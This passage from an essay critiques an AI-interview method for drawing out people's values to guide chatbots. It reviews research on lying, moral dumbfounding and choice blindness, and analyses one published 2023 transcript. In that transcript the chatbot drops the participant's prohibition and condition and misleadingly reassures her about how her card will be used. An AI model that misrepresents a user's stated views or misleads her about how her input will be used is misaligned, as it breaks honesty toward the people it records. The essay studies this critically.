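Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and subtracting the second from the fourth gives (1 − C)N, the part played by norms. In one set of experiments, Gawronski and colleagues gave participants a second mental task to do at the same time. In this model, the distraction mainly made people less willing to act, whatever the norm or the benefits. Earlier researchers had thought it made people care less about consequences.

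The model is less informative about individuals. Suppose half of a group always follow the norm and half always follow the consequences. Pooling their answers gives C = 0.5 and N = 1. A group in which everyone follows the consequences half the time and the norm the other half would give the same numbers, even though only the first group contains people with absolute constraints. Baron and his colleague Geoffrey Goodwin have also objected that participants may not see the norms and consequences in a dilemma as its writers intended.

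An interviewer can still use the idea behind the four versions. A woman who never lies may dislike saying anything awkward, and if so, she will also stay silent when honesty requires her to speak. Asking whether she would correct a friend's false belief, even to her own disadvantage, would help show whether she is committed to truthfulness or prefers to stay silent.

### Imagined agreements

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, studied how people decide when an exception to a rule is justified. Suppose a company's employees must submit a progress report by 5pm on Friday. An employee who spent all day helping her supervisor through a crisis can probably submit it late. But if the supervisor has complained that she isn't getting enough done, she probably can't. Levine and colleagues propose that people decide such cases by imagining what everyone affected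 would agree to if they could discuss it, a process they call virtual bargaining.

Levine and colleagues tested people's judgements about situations they were unlikely to have met. In one, a stranger offers a man called Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. The neighbour hasn't agreed, and the rule about other people's property is clear, but Hank might be able to satisfy him with a share of the money. Levine and colleagues report that people sometimes base their judgements on what they imagine those involved would agree to, and that neither rules alone nor outcomes alone can explain the results.

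Sydney Levine also studied a more familiar rule, against cutting in line, with Edmond Awad and others. Participants judged whether people could go ahead of others in several everyday settings. The researchers' model of how the details affected these judgements predicted them more accurately than standard machine-learning methods did. People didn't treat the rule as absolute, but cutting in line is a milder offence than lying, and few of them would have said it was never allowed.

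Levine and colleagues mention "don't lie" as another rule that people may handle through imagined agreement. People can agree beforehand to be lied to, even though, as Korsgaard points out, nobody can agree to a lie while knowing it is one. A dying man might have told his daughter years ago that he would rather not hear bad news at the end, or she might guess this without being told. An interviewer could ask a participant whether anyone would want her to lie to them. If she says their wishes wouldn't matter, she probably isn't relying on an imagined agreement.

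### When people think a lie is right

In experiments on lying, some people make exceptions to the rule against it and others refuse to. Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy described a game in 2012 in which one player sends another a message about the result of a die roll, and the message affects how much money each receives. In one version, a false message would leave both players better off, but a large fraction of participants told the truth. Their honesty cost them money and benefited nobody, so it is hard to explain as concern for the other player.

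These are the clearest cases of people treating "don't lie" as more than a means to good results. But the sums were small, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would refuse to tell a lie that saved a life. In the terms of the bedside example, they gave honesty some weight for its own sake, but we don't know how much.

Emma Levine, a researcher who studies deception, asked when people think lying is ethical. In work published in 2022, she found that people generally approve of deception, and want others to deceive them, when it prevents unnecessary harm, meaning that the truth would hurt the listener and be of little use to them. She identified eight unwritten standards for when deception is acceptable. Most people recognise these standards once someone states them, though people also commonly say that lying is wrong.

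Many people who say "never lie" would accept these exceptions if an interviewer described them, but wouldn't think of them unprompted, so recording their first answer as an absolute rule would misrepresent them. The interviewer can describe one or two such cases, ideally including the dying man, and write down which lies the participant would allow. Participants who still reject every lie are much more likely to mean "never".

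### Whether "why?" finds a reason or produces one

MGE's interviewer also asks for the good thing behind the rule. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described what can happen when people have no answer. They told students a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and decide not to do it again. Most students said this was wrong. When they gave reasons, such as the danger of birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the story had ruled them out. Many students ran out of reasons but kept their judgement, a state the researchers called moral dumbfounding.

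Haidt took this as evidence that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, many values an interviewer finds behind a rule will be reasons the participant came up with during the interview. They may be good reasons, and she may sincerely accept them, but they wouldn't be why she holds the rule.

Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this reading in 2015. They found that many participants thought the siblings would probably come to harm whatever the story said, so harm was a real reason for them. Others thought incest was wrong in itself. Once the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly any dumbfounded participants remained.

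Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people may endorse a reason on a list without having relied on it. They counted a reason as a participant's own only if the participant had also given it unprompted. In two of their studies, they also checked whether people who appealed to harm applied that reason consistently to other cases. Few did, and the researchers again found dumbfounding.

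Much of this dispute concerns whether "it breaks a rule" is a reason. A woman who says that lying is wrong but can't say what good the rule enables looks dumbfounded if only a further benefit counts as a reason, but she has already given a reason if a norm can be one. MGE's interview question is based on the view that only a further benefit counts, which psychologists haven't established. Mallon and Nichols add, in *Dual processes and moral rules*, that consulting a rule one already knows takes little effort, so a quick answer needn't come from emotion or habit. May (2014) writes in *Moral Judgment and Deontology* that experiments suggest ordinary people often reason by deontological rules without being aware of it, so even a person who can't state her principle may be following one.

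Haidt's procedure and McHugh's standard suggest how an interviewer could check a participant's reason for a rule. If a participant says her rule against lying protects trust, the interviewer can describe a lie that nobody would ever discover and ask whether it would be all right. If she still says no, she either doubts the lie would stay hidden, as Royzman's participants might, or has a reason other than trust. The interviewer should ask which before writing a card about trust.

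People can also defend a view they never held. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements about general principles or current issues. A slip of paper concealed in the survey sheet then replaced two of the statements with their opposites but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. When the researchers asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view, and many argued coherently for it.

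The researchers called this choice blindness. It is a serious problem for any method that, like MGE, relies on people approving text they didn't write. If people can miss the reversal of an opinion they gave a few minutes earlier, they can also miss it when a chatbot turns their "never" into something to watch for. The comparison isn't exact, because the Swedish participants thought they were reading their own answers, whereas an MGE participant knows that the chatbot wrote the card and can ask for changes. But her approval is still weak evidence that the card has kept what she said.

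Recording the participant's rule separately, before asking why, would limit the damage, because the chatbot could then show her own sentence next to the finished card and ask whether anything is missing. Any reason she gives can also go on the card, marked as her answer to a question so that nobody mistakes it for something she said unprompted.

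## What the 500-person trial shows about participants who began with rules

In the 2023 trial of MGE, participants who began with a rule nearly always finished with a values card. When asked afterward, most participants said the values expressed what they cared about. Their answers show that they liked the cards, but not whether the cards preserved what participants who began with rules had meant. The one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish in full gives some reason to doubt that they did.

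### The trial and its results

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of the three scenarios and completed the interview and the voting. The median session lasted 15 minutes. The process produced 85 distinct cards and 100 links between them.

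| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their own value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The 97% of participants who reached a card include people who started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". About 15 people never reached a card, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't say what those people had started with. Some may have kept repeating a rule, or they may have lost interest. The 97% would also include anyone for whom the chatbot found nothing behind a rule and wrote a card about something else.

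Of the 500 participants, 89.1% felt well represented and about 55 did not. Say 50 participants held a rule that their card left out, and half of them minded. Those 25 could all be among the 55, so the overall figure could still be 89.1%.

### Ideological openings

Klingefjord and colleagues checked whether participants' first messages affected how they felt at the end. They prompted a language model to rate each first message from 1 to 5 for ideology, looking for political slogans that ignore the details of the question, strong judgements about how other people live, and attempts to persuade the reader. They then sorted the messages into three groups (not, slightly and very ideological) and compared the groups' answers to the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" They found no correlation between how ideological a first message was and how the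 participant answered.

The trial's best evidence on this question is that apparently few people with strong convictions felt that the chatbot was trying to convert them, though one might expect them to.

The rating doesn't identify which statements are rules. "I would never lie to her, whatever she wanted to hear" is a rule, but it should get a low score because it contains no slogan, judges nobody else's life and isn't trying to persuade anyone. "My body, my choice" should get a high score, though it is a slogan rather than a rule. All three groups probably contained some people who began with rules, so the result could hide a difference between them and everyone else. The survey question also covers both the values people submitted and the ones they voted for, so a participant with a poor card could truthfully say yes because she had voted for good ones. And a correlation would be hard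 to detect because about nine in ten people are content, which leaves little variation.

A researcher with the participants' first messages and survey answers could repeat the analysis with a better measure. They could sort the messages by hand into rules, slogans and considerations, mark which rules were prohibitions, and compare how satisfied each group was. The Meaning Alignment Institute announced in 2023 that it was releasing open data about the participants, their experience and their contributions.

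### Two control groups

To have something to compare the satisfaction scores with, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two discussions on Pol.is, each with 300 people who were also representative of the United States. The first repeated Collective Constitutional AI's request for chatbot rules and used 25 of its starting statements. The second used MGE's abortion scenario and opening question, and its starting statements were the first 25 answers that MGE participants had typed to the chatbot.

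The second group is the more useful comparison here because its members voted on 25 answers that MGE participants had given before the chatbot questioned them, so any rules among those answers remained rules.

Both processes ended with a survey scored from 1 to 5. Klingefjord and colleagues report that MGE scored higher on every relevant question, including whether people trusted the process and whether their contributions captured what they care about. This counts in MGE's favour, because people who talked to the chatbot felt better represented than people who voted on statements about the same girl and the same decision.

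But the groups differed in more than the form of the final text. MGE participants had an interviewer who asked about their lives and thanked them for their thoughtfulness, and people tend to like that regardless of what the interviewer writes down afterwards. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which trust was lowest among participants who could neither express their views in their own words nor see how the process combined people's votes. These participants called the process hollow. Methods that don't use values cards can also get high ratings. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that 87% of participants in its group discussions on policy found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, and 75% tended to trust the process.

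A third control group would have separated these effects. Its members would have had the same interview, but the chatbot would have recorded their rules in their own words at the end.

### An interview that began with "Don't do it"

The published interview is with a woman who chose the abortion scenario. She told the girl to do what Jesus would want and added, "Don't do it." She wrote that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul, so an abortion would be murder. The ideology prompt rated her answer the most ideological response to this scenario.

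Her message contains a prohibition and several reasons for it, any of which the chatbot could have explored. Instead it observed that she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, and asked about a decision she had based on these values. She answered with more argument, saying that God says "Thou shalt not kill", that people in ancient times had ways of aborting babies, and that God never exempted babies from this law. She was interpreting a commandment, much as a lawyer argues that a statute has no exception for a certain case.

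The chatbot asked the participant again about a difficult decision she had faced. She said that in college, when she was already a Christian, she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. The chatbot replied that she seemed to have been torn between her situation and her faith, which she hadn't said. She explained that she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot concluded from this that she valued the process of maturing and reflecting.

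The chatbot then asked what she pays attention to at such moments. She said she thinks about how others would feel and doesn't just focus on herself. She remembered being scared and worried, and not fully considering the outcome. The chatbot turned this into a description of how she makes decisions now, in which she pays attention to her own fear and worry, other people's feelings, and outcomes. But she had mentioned the fear when describing a time she nearly did something she now thinks gravely wrong.

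She replied that these things would help if she remembered to look to the Bible, which gives guidance for almost any situation. The chatbot described the Bible as something she consults alongside the rest, and asked whether it made her more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both.

The chatbot never asked what good thing her rule was meant to enable, although the published strategies suggest this question for participants who offer a rule. Instead, it went straight to her personal history. The interview therefore can't show how that question works in practice, only what happened to her rule when the chatbot kept asking about attention.

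### What the card kept

The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", summarized as "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." Under the card, a model should look for decisions the user bases on religion, "feelings of loyalty and blessing" in someone who follows its principles, actions that fit the user's faith, and the consequences of departing from it.

| What she told the chatbot | What the card contains |
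|---|---|
| "Don't do it", because abortion is murder | Nothing |
| God's law against killing makes no exception for babies | Nothing |
| She thinks of how others would feel | Nothing |
| She had not considered the full outcome of her actions | Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs |
| Christians should look to the Bible for guidance | Any user's own religious beliefs |
| The card should apply only to fellow Christians | Nothing |

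The "feelings of loyalty and blessing" came from the chatbot, since she had mentioned neither.

Some of this is poor work by the chatbot. It could have written a card listing how other people would feel, outcomes that are easy to miss when frightened, and Bible passages that bear on the decision. That card would have fitted the format and been much closer to what she said. The trial ran on GPT-4 in 2023, and a current model would probably do better, but the format would still have no place for "Don't do it".

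Her condition was lost in a different way. When the chatbot showed her the card, she wrote "Yes exactly", as long as the user was a Christian. It replied that the card was specific to her values and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot asked whether the card was accurate for only her own interactions with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians", she replied. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript shows no revised card, although participants are supposed to be able to ask for changes until they are satisfied.

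The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the participant's value ended up in a branch about religion in the moral graph, which is meant to guide how a model treats everybody. The conversation had changed subject twice. It began with what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the girl, moved to how the participant had made a decision in her own life, and ended with how ChatGPT should treat the participant. She approved the card, with a condition, as an answer to the last question, but in the graph it serves as an answer to the first.

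The girl in the scenario is a Christian, so the participant's condition was met there. But the graph ties its links to short descriptions such as "when the user has a decision to make", which don't mention religion. The card also differs from the participant's view even for Christians. If the girl belonged to a church that accepts abortion in her circumstances, a model following the card would help her act on that belief, but the participant had told her not to have the abortion.

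A better defence is that no public chatbot could adopt her condition, since it would have to refuse to encourage Muslims and Buddhists. Most people would agree, but that is a reason for other participants to outvote her, which they could do only if the process had recorded what she thought. Instead, the graph shows her holding a view she rejected when the chatbot asked her to approve it.

Her interview may also have served as evidence that MGE brings out expert knowledge. To test this, Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to find participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. It found 60 conversations, and the value those participants gave most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the rankings as more people took part. The woman had said that she would have had an abortion if she had been pregnant, so the prompt may well have counted her among the 60. If it did, the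 researchers treated her as an expert, but the graph couldn't include the conclusion she had drawn from her experience, because it was a prohibition.

### The reply that participants endorse their cards

Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success, saying that it captured what she attends to and that her card was already "a substantial reduction in ideology". The card that won in her branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", goes further in the same direction by having ChatGPT consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

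This counts as success if the aim is to reduce ideology, since a card then does better the further it moves from a message like hers. But if the aim is to record what she values, each move away from her message needs a justification, and the one offered is that participants endorse the result.

The Meaning Alignment Institute makes a stronger claim in its 2023 report, that people endorse the cards as showing what they care about "even more than their prior responses". If that held for people who began with rules, it would be the best available answer to the objection, because they would have compared the rule with the card and chosen the card. But the report gives no figures for this comparison. It does say that Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did, which counts against the suspicion that the process mainly pleases progressives.

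Klingefjord and colleagues also describe the 89% in two different ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix on ideology reports the same result as 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsing the wiser one ahead of their own. These are different opinions, because a participant can accept her value's place in the graph as fair and still think the voters were wrong, and someone with a firm prohibition is especially likely to do so.

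Endorsement is weak evidence, as the Swedish experiment with reversed survey answers suggests. The Meaning Alignment Institute also acknowledges that participants judged only the process and had never used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. A participant in *AI and Collective Decisions* described reacting this way, saying it was great when a proposal passed, but "when it fails, I question legitimacy".

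Klingefjord and colleagues chose the interview with the Christian woman because her first message was the most ideological one in its scenario, so the interview may be much worse than a typical one. The transcript shows that the process can drop a prohibition and a condition that the participant repeated, but not how often that happened among the other 499 participants.

### Later work

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a second run in 2023, with 100 scenarios instead of three and participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting people and running the chatbot would cost $50,000. It also planned to generate replies from people's cards and check that the replies reflected the values those people had meant to express, which would test accuracy much better than the survey did. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger moral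 graph.

The model released that year, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, was trained on different data. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that learned from synthetic conversations. To create them, a language model followed a chain of prompts to identify the attentional policies that suited a user's situation, then wrote a reply based on them. *WiseLLama-8B* marks the parts of its answers that a particular value inspired, which could help people audit it. But because a language model supplied the policies, the project provides little evidence about how faithfully an interview records a person's values.

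In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for this stage, Klingefjord promised an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper within four to six months. His final report to the funders gives no results, and no paper accompanies the model, according to its page. The Meaning Alignment Institute's later posts cover model integrity, an economy after human-level AI, and the alignment of institutions.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026), a later study by other researchers, compared two constitutions for an AI model. One was drawn from people's reasons and values, and the other from ICAI, a method that infers principles from people's choices between answers. Of 51 participants, 41 personally preferred the one based on reasons, and nearly as many preferred it for governing AI. This supports Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe's view that developers should ask people for their reasons. However, the explanation participants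 gave most often was how a constitution dealt with facts and misinformation, and a demand for factual accuracy is close to a rule. The study also did not test whether either constitution recorded any one person's view correctly.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A direct test would ask whether a participant's rule or her card better predicts what she later accepts. It could run as follows:

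1. Participants say what an AI system should do in a scenario. The researchers select everyone whose first answer is a rule and store it word for word.
2. A random half of them go through the MGE interview at once and approve a card.
3. Two weeks later, everyone reads a dozen new messages to a chatbot, each with a reply, and marks the reply acceptable or unacceptable. The other half then go through the interview.
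4. Judges who know nothing else about a participant predict her verdicts from her rule, from her card, from both together, or from the card of a stranger who chose the same scenario.

Participants mark each reply separately, since a ranking can't record a refusal.

The new messages should be ones on which the rule and the card lead to different predictions. For the woman in the published interview, they might include the first two of these:

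| Message to the chatbot, and its reply | Prediction from her own words | Prediction from her card |
|---|---|---|
| A Muslim asks for help keeping the Ramadan fast, and the chatbot encourages him | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| A Christian whose church accepts abortion asks for help deciding, and the chatbot helps her follow her church | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| A Christian asks for help reading the Bible every day, and the chatbot suggests a plan | Acceptable | Acceptable |

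Let a(R), a(C) and a(R, C) be the shares of verdicts that the judges predict correctly from the rule, from the card and from both. Two differences then matter:

What the card lost = a(R, C) − a(C)

What the interview found = a(R, C) − a(R)

If the first difference is close to zero, developers lose almost nothing by discarding the rule, and the objection to MGE matters little in practice. If the second is close to zero, developers learned almost nothing from the interview beyond the rule itself. Both differences could easily be large, in which case developers should keep both the rule and what they learned from the interview.

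Messages like the third one can hide whether the rule or the card predicts better. If the two lead to the same prediction for nine messages in ten, the rule's overall accuracy would be only ten percentage points higher even if it were right every time they differed. When they differ, exactly one is right, so the researchers can count how often it is the rule. They would need about 200 independent verdicts on those messages to detect reliably that the rule is right 60% of the time rather than 50%. Verdicts by the same person aren't independent, so a few hundred participants who began with rules would be safer.

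Having half the participants give their verdicts before the interview shows whether the interview changes people's views. If cards predict well only for those who had the interview first, the chatbot probably altered their views. Sometimes this would be moral learning, as defenders of MGE could argue, but the card would then record what a participant came to think while talking to the chatbot. A developer who wanted to know what the public already valued would have to look at participants' first answers.

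A rule could also be a poor predictor of a person's verdicts. Many people who say "never" accept exceptions once they see them, so their verdicts on small or unusual cases might match the card more closely than the rule. That would support the interviewer's practice of asking further questions.

If a stranger's card predicts a participant's verdicts almost as well as her own card does, the cards describe what most people in a scenario think and contain little about her. Researchers could also run an easier check that needs no verdicts, by showing each participant either her own card or a stranger's, described in the same way, and asking how well it expresses what she cares about. If people approved strangers' cards nearly as often as their own, the 89.1% would mostly reflect how agreeable the cards are to read.
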